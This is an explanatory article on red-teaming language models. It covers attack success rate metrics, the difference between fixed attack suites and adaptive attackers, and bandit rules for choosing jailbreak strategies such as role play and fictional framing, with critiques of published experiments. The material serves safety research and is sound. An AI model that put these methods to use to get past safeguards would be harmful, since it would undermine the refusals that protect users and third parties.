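# Adaptive attackers, self-play and fixed attack suites in testing language models for safety failures

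## What an attack test consists of, and what can adapt

Companies that release language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a burglary or with harassing a named person. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may still comply when someone rewords it, wraps it in a story or simply sends it again. An input that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Developers look for these failures by attacking their own models, which is known as red teaming. They can send every model the same fixed list of attack prompts, or they can use an adaptive attacker, which looks at each answer before deciding what to try next. A fixed list takes few resources and is easy to repeat. An adaptive attacker takes more, and two runs seldom send the same prompts, so it is worth using only if it finds failures that the list would miss.

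### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a harmful request, such as one for a phishing email. An attacker, which may be a person, a program or another language model, turns the request into a prompt or sends it unchanged. The defender, which is the tested model together with its safeguards, then answers. These safeguards are the model's standing instructions, any filters on its input and output, and the settings that control how randomly it picks its words. A judge (a person, a model or a simple classifier) decides whether the answer counts as a safety failure. If it does not, the attacker may try again until it reaches its limit on attempts.

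*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding, for a given goal G, a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the defender's answer to P. This definition does not specify which answers the judge should count as failures. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts any answer in which the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, including malicious code that does not run. It uses this rule to separate how safe a model is from how capable it is. Other judges count only specific and convincing answers, and all judges make mistakes.

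An attack's budget is hard to define. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts queries to the defender, on the grounds that every attack has to make them, that providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send too many hostile ones, and that anyone can count them from outside. It records queries to the attacker's own model separately. Query counts vary widely between attacks. Chao and colleagues ran two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. In PAIR, one language model proposes prompts and revises them after seeing the defender's replies; it succeeded on 69% of requests with an average of 34 queries. GCG, which uses the defender's internal gradients to build a string of characters to append to the request, succeeded on 80% and needed about 256,000 queries.

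### One set of results, five success rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, that the judge scores as failures of the defender. The "or" in that definition causes a good deal of trouble. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR over attacks: of N prompts aimed at one harmful behaviour, the fraction that elicit it. Yet published figures usually give the fraction of requests that the attacker got answered, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, and the number of tries behind each request varies from paper to paper. ASR@k makes the number explicit. It is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds:

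ASR@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

Here n is the number of requests, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge scores attempt j on request i as a failure of the defender and 0 otherwise. The invented results below show how much the choice matters.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | At least one harmful? | All harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | harmful | harmful | yes | yes |
| B | harmful | harmful | safe | yes | no |
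| C | safe | harmful | safe | yes | no |
| D | safe | safe | harmful | yes | no |
| E | safe | safe | safe | no | no |

Seven of the fifteen attempts succeed, so ASR over attempts is 47%. ASR@1 is 40%, because the first attempt succeeds only on A and B. ASR@2 is 60% and ASR@3 is 80%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule to measure whether an attack works consistently, counting a request only if every attempt on it succeeds. That rule gives 20% here.

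Many attackers stop at the first success on each request. In this example, such an attacker would have sent ten prompts instead of fifteen, an average of two per request. He et al. report this average alongside ASR because two attackers can reach the same rate with very different numbers of prompts.

More attempts raise ASR@k even when the attack doesn't improve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p = 1%, this chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts. The formula does not hold for an adaptive attacker, whose tenth attempt should be more likely to succeed than its first, but it gives the rate that such an attacker has to beat.

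Researchers have sometimes compared attacks without accounting for how many attempts each was allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison in which a method that varies the target model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The first method was allowed 392 responses per request and the second was allowed one. They also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the judges differed, and both are probably too high because answering many of the 160 requests would not have violated the providers' policies on any reasonable reading.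 Even so, a fair baseline for an attack allowed 50 attempts is the unaltered request sent 50 times.

Changing the call budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a comparison by He and colleagues, TAP used an attacker model to search for prompts, while Best-of-N sent randomly altered copies of the request until one worked. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five calls, 60.5% to 43.5%. After a hundred calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, a reversal that a paper reporting only one of these budgets would have missed.

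### Lists of requests and lists of attack prompts

A fixed suite is a set of attack prompts written in advance and sent unchanged to every defender. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public benchmarks from 2024, are only partly fixed suites, though people often describe them as entirely fixed.

HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, in areas from cybercrime and chemical weapons to copyright and harassment. It sets 100 aside for development and forbids tuning an attack or a defence on the other 410. The behaviours are requests, and someone has to run an attack method on them to get attack prompts. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 such methods against 33 models. One method sends the behaviour as written, another uses jailbreaks that people had already devised, and GCG and PAIR search for new prompts. The same 510 behaviours can therefore be used in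 a test with no adaptation or in one with a great deal.

JailbreakBench keeps its harmful requests separate from its attack prompts. The 100 requests fall into ten categories, and each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic to check whether a defender refuses too much. The finished attack prompts are in an archive of "artifacts", stored with the defender's responses, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries used. Chao and colleagues built the archive because so many papers had withheld their prompts that nobody could check the results.

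Any attacker, including one that learns, can use the harmful requests in a benchmark. The finished prompts are a fixed suite, a record of what worked on a particular model at one time. Disputes about "static benchmarks" often confuse the two. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object strongly to testing new defences with old jailbreak prompts, but they take the requests for their own adaptive jailbreaks from HarmBench. This is consistent, because they object to reusing the wording of the attacks and not to the choice of harms.

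The JailbreakBench results illustrate the problem with testing a defence on old prompts. GCG's prompts succeeded on 80% of requests against Vicuna without defences. When Chao and colleagues sent the same prompts to Vicuna behind a filter for improbable text, the rate fell to 3%. It fell to 4% behind SmoothLLM, a defence that answers on the basis of several slightly scrambled copies of the input. But GCG had fitted those prompts to a model without the defences, and Chao and colleagues warn that re-used prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. A new search against the defended model might raise the rate a lot or not at all.

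Prompts also become outdated. The most popular hand-written template on a public jailbreak site worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna but on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against it. Tests that use the same list of requests can still differ in other ways. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that HarmBench standardises its requests and judges but leaves testers to choose among the variants of any one attack.

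### Four levels of adaptation

Attackers at the lowest level do not adapt. These include fixed suites and Best-of-N, which varies its prompts at random and uses the defender's replies only to decide when to stop.

A more adaptive attacker chooses from a list of strategies it already has, which are reusable types of attack such as role play or a hypothetical framing. It tracks which strategies have worked on this defender and gives the promising ones more of the remaining attempts. It usually does this with a bandit rule, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose success rates are unknown at the start. It cannot try a strategy that isn't on its list.

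At the next level, the attacker uses feedback to write new attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop common to most of these attackers, in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the defender's responses, selects the best prompts, and updates whatever produces the next batch. The proposer can be a gradient method like GCG, a language model being trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for prompts that succeed, a search procedure that mutates earlier prompts, or a person.

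These attackers differ in how much they carry over from one request to the next, so the number of queries per request can make an attacker look more efficient than it is. Some start each request from nothing, while a trained attacker uses what it learned in training. One attack in JailbreakBench, a random search that starts from a prepared template and a precomputed string, averaged two queries per request against Vicuna. That count excludes the queries used to prepare the template and the string.

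At the top level the defender learns as well. HarmBench includes an early example, a training method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each of 500 rounds, GCG improves eight of them against the current model, and R2D2 then trains the model to refuse those eight. The attacks change as the defender does, but the procedure that writes them stays the same. In self-play the attacker learns too. Attacker and defender, often one model in two roles, both train on the games they play against each other. The aim at this level is mainly to produce a safer model, and an ASR recorded during training applies to a defender that will have changed by the next round.

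An attacker can use knowledge of the defence at any of these levels. Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each one. Choosing an attack to suit the defence is also adaptation, and it happens before the attacker sends the first prompt.

### The first experiments

The idea of using one language model to attack another at scale goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team had a model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and used a classifier to judge whether the replies were offensive. Before any attack training, 3.7% of the replies (18,444) were offensive. The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.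 With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 human attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Anthropic had hired 324 crowdworkers to hold short open-ended conversations with models of several sizes and rate their own success from 0 to 4. At every turn the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful, so each turn gave them two chances at a harmful one. These fully adaptive attackers did not find models prefaced with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation significantly harder to attack successfully than plain ones, although Anthropic's earlier fixed tests had suggested that such prefacing was an effective safety measure. The two kinds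 of test did not measure quite the same thing, so the contrast is only suggestive. The human attacks were also narrow, since about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of them.

The question is whether an attacker that learns finds more failures than a fixed suite for the same effort, and whether it finds different ones. The two answers can differ. Perez and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded more than ten times as often as the untrained one, but fixing a single weakness might have eliminated most of its successes. A test's coverage is how much of the range of distinct failures it reaches, and a test with a higher attack success rate (ASR) can have lower coverage.

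## How a bandit chooses the next attack strategy

An attacker that chooses from a list of strategies can learn how well each one works only by trying it, and each attempt with a poor strategy is one it could have made with a better one. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines, called arms, by playing them without knowing their payout rates.

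In attack testing, each arm is an attack strategy, and the reward is 1 if the judge counts the defender's answer as a safety failure and 0 if not. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses ten arms, including role play, slang and historical scenarios, and trains a separate prompt writer for each. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) uses seven, all of them multi-turn attacks on coding assistants. Its attacker was built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition that limited how many conversations attacking teams could have with each defender. The bandit is a small part of such a system. It counts successes and attempts for each arm and picks an arm, and other components write the prompt.

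### Regret

Suppose that strategy i succeeds with a fixed probability μᵢ, and call the highest of these probabilities μ*. An attacker that knew which strategy was best would use it every time and expect nμ* successes in n attempts. Regret is the expected shortfall from that figure:

R(n) = nμ* − E[successes in n attempts] = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[nᵢ]

Here nᵢ is the number of attempts with strategy i, and Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ is the gap between that strategy's success rate and the best strategy's. The second form of the equation is more useful because it shows the expected loss from each attempt. An attempt with a strategy 10 percentage points worse than the best produces 0.1 fewer successes on average.

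No rule can bring regret to zero, since the attacker has to try the inferior strategies to learn that they are inferior. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. With a rule that achieves this slow growth, the attacker wastes a smaller and smaller share of its attempts as the test goes on.

### From round-robin to Thompson sampling

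Round-robin, the simplest rule, tries the strategies in turn, regardless of the results. Its regret grows by the average gap with every attempt throughout the test. It is the natural baseline and also a good way to start a test. In their simulations, Horal and colleagues used round-robin probing for 200 interactions before switching to any other rule.

A greedy rule always uses the strategy with the highest success rate so far, so it can get stuck on a worse one. A strategy that works half the time has a one in four chance of failing on its first two attempts, and the greedy rule may then never try it again.

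Epsilon-greedy addresses this by having the attacker pick a strategy at random with probability ε and otherwise use the one with the best record. Ziakas and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and Horal and colleagues to 0.3. Because the random attempts never stop, regret keeps growing in proportion to n even after the attacker has found the best strategy. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/n reduces this to logarithmic growth. Their proof requires a lower bound on the gap between the best strategy and the runner-up, which an attacker seldom has. In their simulations, with two or ten arms and 100,000 plays, the shrinking version was nearly always the best rule when well tuned, but its performance deteriorated quickly when it was not.

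Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules explore on purpose instead of at random. After trying each strategy once, the attacker computes a score for every strategy and uses the one with the highest:

UCBᵢ = μ̂ᵢ + c √(ln n / nᵢ)

The first term, μ̂ᵢ, is the observed success rate of strategy i. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the attacker tries the strategy and grows slowly while it tries others, so no strategy is permanently abandoned. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. Auer and colleagues used c = √2 in the version they called UCB1. That value comes from a standard inequality, which limits the chance that a strategy's true success rate lies above its score to at most n⁻⁴. A strategy can therefore score high because it works well or because the attacker has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to try it.

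Thompson sampling comes from a 1933 paper by Thompson that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) treats as the start of the field. It replaces the bonus with a probability distribution over each strategy's success rate. Each strategy starts with Beta(1,1), under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, its distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Before each attempt, the attacker draws one success rate from each strategy's distribution and uses the strategy with the highest draw. A strategy with few attempts has a wide distribution, which occasionally produces a draw high enough for the attacker to try it again. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the best strategy has the highest draw most of the time.

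### Three strategies after thirty attempts

Suppose an attacker has made 30 attempts with three strategies. Strategy A has succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, B in 4 of 8, and C in 0 of 2. The table shows each rule's position before and after a third attempt with C, which also fails.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes / attempts | 12 / 20 | 4 / 8 | 0 / 2 |
| Observed success rate | 60% | 50% | 0% |
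| UCB score, c = √2 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| UCB score after C fails again | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| Chance under Thompson sampling | 64.2% | 29.6% | 6.2% |
| Chance after C fails again | 66.7% | 30.6% | 2.7% |
| Chance under epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance after C fails again | 80% | 10% | 10% |

A greedy rule chooses strategy A, while UCB chooses C, the only strategy that has never worked. C's score is 0 + √2 × √(3.40 / 2) = 1.84, where 3.40 is the natural logarithm of 30. This score comes entirely from the exploration bonus, and it can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

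Thompson sampling uses the same record but usually chooses a different strategy. The distributions for A, B and C are Beta(13,9), Beta(5,5) and Beta(1,3). The chance that C's draw exceeds any value x is (1 − x)³. Averaging this over A's distribution gives the chance that C's draw beats A's, which is (9 × 10 × 11) / (22 × 23 × 24), or 8.2%. C's draw must also beat B's, so its chance of selection is 6.2%.

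The rules diverge further after C's third failure. UCB tries C again because its score, 1.51, is still the highest. If that attempt also fails, C's score falls to 1.32 and UCB switches to B. Although A has the best record, UCB won't try it again for about a dozen more attempts if B keeps succeeding about half the time and C keeps failing. Under Thompson sampling, C has a Beta(1,4) distribution after its third failure, and its draw beats A's only 3.9% of the time. Under epsilon-greedy, C keeps its 10% chance however often it fails, because the random attempts ignore the record.

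UCB's choice from the same 30 results depends on c. It picks A if c is below about 0.42, B if c is between 0.42 and 0.77, and C if c is higher. Ziakas and colleagues used √2 and Horal and colleagues used 2, both well into the range where a few failed attempts do little to stop UCB from trying a strategy again. A description of an experiment is therefore incomplete if it says the attacker used UCB but doesn't give the value of c.

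### What the regret guarantee assumes

Auer and colleagues proved that after any number of attempts n, the regret of UCB1 is at most

8 Σᵢ (ln n) / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σᵢ Δᵢ

where the first sum covers only the strategies worse than the best. The gaps sit in the denominator because a close rival takes longer to tell apart from the best strategy.

The bound is correct but almost uninformative for the number of attempts common in attack testing. If the three strategies above have true success rates of 60%, 50% and 0%, the bound for 200 attempts is about 497 lost successes, yet an attacker that only repeated C, the worst strategy, would lose 120. The bound drops below the regret of plain round-robin only after about 3,250 attempts. UCB usually does far better than its bound, so this isn't a reason to avoid it, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a test of a few hundred attempts.

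The theorem also assumes that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a single distribution. Auer and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the expected value of an arm's next reward is the same whatever rewards it has given so far. The arms may also depend on each other. Several ordinary features of attack testing violate even the weaker condition.

Requests differ in difficulty, which can bias the bandit's estimates if the attacker stays with one request until something works, as many do. Drawing a new request at random for every attempt avoids this bias, because a strategy's expected reward is then its average over all requests. Suppose that half the requests are easy and half are hard, and that two strategies each succeed on 80% of attempts at easy requests and 10% at hard ones. An attacker that always tries the same strategy first and uses the other only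 on the remaining requests will record a 45% success rate for the first and 23% for the second. The bandit therefore underrates the second strategy, which was tried mostly on hard requests.

Judges make mistakes, but the bandit's estimates count every verdict as correct. Suppose a judge catches 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whatever the strategy. A strategy with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at a rate of 0.10 + 0.65μ. The strategies keep the same ranking, but every gap between their success rates shrinks by 35%. The number of attempts needed to tell two strategies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the attacker needs about 2.4 times as many.

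Judge errors do more harm when their rate depends on the attack strategy. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 40% of harmless answers when the attack uses a fictional setting. A fictional framing that works 30% of the time would then appear to work 50.5% of the time, while a plainer strategy that works 50% of the time would appear to work only 42.5% of the time. With more attempts, the bandit would favor the worse strategy more strongly. Horal and colleagues considered this risk when choosing a judge for malicious code. They rejected models that caught over 90% of it because those models raised too many false alarms, which would have misdirected the planner. The judge they chose caught 75%, and 88% of the cases it flagged were malicious.

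Attackers have few attempts relative to the number of arms. If an attacker with ten strategies and ten attempts per request started afresh on each request, it would use all its attempts trying each strategy once, and UCB would never affect the choice. Bandit attackers avoid this by carrying their counts from one request to the next, but adding a second decision divides the attempts among more options, so the counts become small again. Horal and colleagues used another bandit to choose among ten categories of malicious goal, such as phishing or ransomware, and kept separate records for each type of attack. UCB spread these choices almost evenly. With c = 2 and 40 attempts over ten categories, each category's bonus is about 1.9, while two success rates can differ by at most 1, so at that point the bonus almost entirely determines which category is chosen. Ziakas and colleagues also acknowledge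 that their bandit may not settle on the best style when queries are tightly limited.

### A defender that changes during the test

A developer may update the defender during a test, so the attacker's earlier records describe only the old version. Between tournaments of the Amazon challenge, for example, the defending teams hardened their models against attacks they had already faced.

An attack's average success rate changes slowly once the attack has a long record. Suppose that A has succeeded in 120 of 200 attempts when an update blocks it completely, and that B's average is 50%. A greedy rule will make 40 failed attempts with A before A's average falls to B's. UCB has the same problem, though its bonus reduces it. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any rule with logarithmic regret when success rates are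 fixed must have regret of order at least T/log T over T attempts when the rates can change abruptly. This bound is only slightly better than the linear regret of a rule that learns nothing.

The two remedies they analysed make the bandit forget. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each new attempt. A result from k attempts ago counts γᵏ, and both the success rate and the number of attempts become weighted sums:

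Nᵢ = Σₛ γᵗ⁻ˢ and μ̂ᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σₛ γᵗ⁻ˢ Xₛ

where t is the current attempt, Xₛ is the verdict on attempt s, and both sums run over the attempts that used strategy i. Sliding-window UCB, Garivier and Moulines' own proposal, is blunter. It computes the ordinary averages over the last τ attempts and ignores everything older. In the example above, a record of A's last 50 attempts, with its 30 successes spread evenly, would fall below B's 50% after nine failures instead of more than 40.

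Even when nothing changes, forgetting makes regret grow with the square root of T instead of its logarithm. Garivier and Moulines show that no rule can do better than the square root if abrupt changes are possible. The attacker also has to choose γ or τ, and the best value depends on how often the defender will change, which the attacker usually doesn't know. In short tests, a more immediate problem is lack of evidence. With γ = 0.95, the weights of all past attempts add up to no more than 20, so an attacker with ten strategies has the equivalent of about two attempts' evidence on each. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that both rules clearly beat ordinary UCB1 in simulated problems with changing rewards, with the sliding window doing slightly better.

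A tester who knows when the model changed can simply discard the counts and start again. Most developers testing their own models know when it changed. Forgetting rules are for outsiders, who send prompts to a commercial service and may not hear that the model behind it is different.

### A defender that reacts

An opponent might also change its behaviour because of what the attacker does. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped all statistical assumptions and let an adversary assign every arm's rewards in advance, in any pattern. Their rule, EXP3, gives each of K arms a weight wᵢ, starting at 1, and chooses at random with probabilities

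pᵢ = (1 − η) wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ + η / K

The second term guarantees every arm a minimum share of the attempts. After an attempt with arm i, the rule multiplies the arm's weight by exp(η × reward / (pᵢK)). Dividing the reward by pᵢ compensates for how rarely some arms are chosen. With three arms and η = 0.3, a success multiplies an arm's weight by 1.35 if the arm had a one-in-three chance of selection, and by 2.7 if it had a one-in-ten chance. Because the choice is random, an opponent that knows the rule still can't predict the next attack with certainty.

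With η suitably tuned, EXP3 falls short of the best single arm by at most 2.63 √(gK ln K) successes in expectation, where g is an upper limit on the best arm's successes. For ten arms and 200 attempts, with g set at 200, that is about 178. The guarantee is weak at this scale, and an attacker facing a stable defender would give up successes for protection it doesn't need. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) presents an algorithm with close to the best possible regret against both stable and changing defenders, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which it faces.

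Rewards that an adversary fixes in advance can be unfavourable to the attacker, but they can't depend on what the attacker does. Standard regret stops making sense when the adversary reacts to the attacker's choices, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares the attacker's results with those of another strategy against the same sequence of defences, even though the defences would have been different if the attacker had used that strategy. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the attacker's results with what it would have achieved by using one strategy from the start, taking into account how the adversary would have reacted.

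Account suspension shows how ordinary regret and policy regret differ. Suppose a provider permanently blocks an account if its first message is a certain type of attack. Every later attempt fails whatever the strategy, so the attacker's ordinary regret is zero from then on, because no other arm would have done better on a blocked account. Its policy regret grows with every attempt, because a different first message would have kept the account open. Arora and colleagues use an opponent with this structure to prove that no bandit rule can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of attempts if the opponent's memory is unlimited. They also describe an opponent that defeats EXP3 by copying its calculations and resisting each arm in proportion to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 moves toward choosing all arms equally often and keeps losing at a steady rate,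 while any single arm, used throughout, would have lost on a share of attempts that shrinks toward zero.

If the opponent's memory covers only its last m rounds, the attacker can limit the effect of earlier strategies by repeating each strategy for a block of more than m attempts and giving the bandit rule one average reward per block. The opponent's reaction to earlier strategies then affects only the start of each block. For EXP3, this yields policy regret of order T^(2/3), which is worse than the usual T^(1/2), and the attacker makes far fewer separate decisions.

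This remedy suits self-play poorly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the defender is trained to maximise the same safety score that the attacker is trained to minimise. What the defender learns from an early attack stays in its weights, and there is no obvious number of rounds m after which it is gone.

### Sharing evidence between arms

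Forgetting and randomising both leave the attacker with less evidence about each arm, when evidence was already scarce. Contextual bandits instead give the attacker more information to use. Before each attempt, the attacker looks at features of the situation, such as the topic of the request or the version of the defender, and uses them to predict each strategy's chance of success. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* places these methods between fixed and adversarial rewards, because success rates may change but the observed context must fully explain the change. A known update to the defender meets this condition, as does a shift from easy topics to hard ones.

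A model that predicts success from features can also pool results across similar arms. Seven strategies and ten categories of harm make 70 combinations, and a bandit that treats them as unrelated needs evidence on each. If the attacker assumes that each strategy has a general strength, each category has a general difficulty, and the two add up, it has only 16 numbers to estimate. An attempt at phishing through role play then also helps estimate how well role play works in every other category.

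Under the additive assumption, a strategy that fails on almost every category but works very well on one looks weak, so the attacker may abandon it before finding the exception. Richer models can represent such exceptions but need more data to learn them. Neural Thompson sampling, for example, uses a neural network to predict success from a description of the strategy and the request.

### The most a bandit can gain

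However good the rule, there is a ceiling on what it can add, and the calculation takes one line. Suppose that success rates are fixed and that an attacker sends a share qᵢ of its attempts to strategy i. Its expected success rate is Σᵢ qᵢμᵢ, an average of the individual rates, which can't exceed the highest of them. Even allocation over K strategies achieves the plain average μ̄ = (1/K) Σᵢ μᵢ. The gain from choosing cleverly is therefore at most

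μ* − μ̄

and after n attempts a rule with regret R(n) has achieved μ* − μ̄ − R(n)/n of it.

If three strategies have true success rates of 60%, 50% and 0%, round-robin averages 36.7%, so the ceiling on a bandit's advantage is 23.3 percentage points. If one strategy in ten works half the time and the others never do, the ceiling is 45 points. If all ten work equally well, it is zero, and the bandit does no better than choosing at random. The ceiling depends only on the list of strategies and the defender, so a bandit may beat round-robin by a wide margin because the list contains several useless strategies.

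A tester can use a round-robin pilot to estimate the most a bandit could gain over round-robin before building one, but subtracting the average success rate from the best strategy's observed rate tends to overestimate that gain. If ten strategies all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten attempts, the best observed rate will average about 74% by luck alone. The tester would then expect a gain of about 24 points when no gain is possible.

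A bandit can achieve a higher success rate if it observes the context, such as the topic of each request. Suppose strategy A works on 80% of fraud requests and 20% of malware requests, strategy B does the reverse, and the two topics are equally common. Both strategies average 50%, so an ordinary bandit, which ignores the topic, does no better than splitting its attempts evenly between them. A contextual bandit that learns which strategy works best on each topic can reach 80%.

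So far, this section has measured success by ASR over attempts. Many tests instead report ASR@k, where one success per request is enough, so looking for the best single strategy is the wrong goal. Suppose that strategy A always works on 60 requests out of 100 and never on the rest, while strategy B works on exactly the other 40. A perfect bandit settles on A, which minimises its regret but scores only 60% on ASR@2, because repeating A fails on the same 40 requests. An attacker that tries each strategy once on every request scores 100%. For this reason, some designs reward the bandit only for failures it has not found before.

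## What bandit attackers have found in experiments

To show that choosing between strategies helped, an experiment must also run an attacker that doesn't choose. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 include such a baseline in some form. Their results range from a gain of two or three percentage points to a fivefold increase in successes.

### Seven strategies against three models

Horal and colleagues simulated the Amazon competition to decide which planner to enter. The arms were their seven attack strategies, and they used their own judge models to determine whether each conversation had produced malicious code or explanations. Each planner had 200 scored conversations after the 200 round-robin probing ones. At five turns each, these 400 conversations required about 2,000 queries per planner and target.

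| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB, c = 2 | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Horal and colleagues describe all the adaptive planners as significantly better than round-robin, but this is clear only on Claude. For two planners with success rates p₁ and p₂ over 200 conversations each, the standard error of the difference is

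√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 200]

and twice this figure is roughly a 95% margin. On Claude, Thompson sampling leads round-robin by 41.5 points with a margin of 9, and even epsilon-greedy's lead of 28 points is about three times its margin. On Llama, the bandits lead by 6 or 7 points with a margin of about 8, so chance could explain the whole difference. Nova Pro is a borderline case, with leads of 5 to 7.5 points and margins of between 7 and 8. UCB and Thompson sampling never differ by more than 5 points on any target, which is too little to rank them.

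The Llama baseline, round-robin, also contains an error. Its successes by strategy are listed as 16, 23, 24, 27, 25, 24 and 25, which add up to 164, or 82%, but the printed total is 156, or 78%. The other three planners' successes add up correctly. If 82% is right, the bandits gained only 2 or 3 points on Llama.

The bandits could hardly have gained more. Pooling the counts from all four planners gives a better estimate of each strategy's success rate on Llama. Six of the seven strategies succeed in 80% to 87% of conversations, and the seventh, which starts from harmless coding requests, succeeds in 62%. The best rate is 87% and the average is 81%, so a bandit could beat the average by at most about 6 points.

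The Claude result is much stronger, but its baseline looks low. Horal and colleagues also tested each strategy separately. Averaging the best reported version of each gives 78% on Llama and 77% on Nova Pro, close to what round-robin scored in the simulations. On Claude the same average is 44%, well above round-robin's 29%. The best single strategy reached 66% in the separate tests, which would limit the gain from choosing strategies well to 22 points, yet Thompson sampling gained 41.5 points over round-robin. The simulations may have used different versions of the attacks, since the team kept revising them. Measured against 44%, Thompson sampling would still be ahead by 26 points, far more than chance would produce.

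The scores also leave out the probing conversations. This is appropriate for the competition, which did not count them towards the result, but a developer pays for every conversation. If the probing stage on Claude succeeded at round-robin's rate, Thompson sampling's success rate over all 400 conversations was about 50%, about 21 percentage points higher than round-robin's.

Thompson sampling also dropped a strategy that worked. RedTreez, which plans a conversation as a tree of possible moves and replies, succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations with Llama in the round-robin run. Thompson sampling never used it in its 200 scored conversations, and UCB used it only 13 times, probably because RedTreez had unlucky results in the probing stage. Dropping RedTreez barely lowered Thompson sampling's ASR, because other strategies worked about as well. But a developer who treated the planner's choices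 as a list of the model's weaknesses would have missed a serious one.

Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition, partly because it spread its attempts more evenly. In further simulations on Llama, they used UCB to select the strategy and tested each of the four planners for selecting the category of malicious goal. Success rates ranged from 84% for round-robin to 87.5% for epsilon-greedy. The team picked epsilon-greedy for this task, although differences this small could easily be due to chance in such short runs.

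### Ten trained attack styles

In Red-Bandit, the system built by Ziakas and colleagues, each arm is a copy of Mistral 7B with a small add-on trained for one attack style. Training rewarded the attacker when Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged its prompt as unsafe, so it required no queries to the defender. During a test, Llama Guard classifies the defender's answers instead, and the bandit uses the results to choose the next style.

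Ziakas and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of the training from that of the bandit, which here was epsilon-greedy. They tested four versions against Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request, and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases.

| ASR@1 | Style chosen at random | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained prompt writer | 38.5% | 50.9% |
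| Trained prompt writers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The requests came from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, of which Ziakas and colleagues kept a fifth for testing. If the ablation used all 104 test requests, the bandit succeeded on 13 more requests than random choice did with the untrained writer, but only three more with the trained ones. The gain probably shrank because training improved the weaker styles most, which made choosing at random less of a disadvantage. The bandit concentrated on a few styles about as strongly in both cases, so it had not become less selective.

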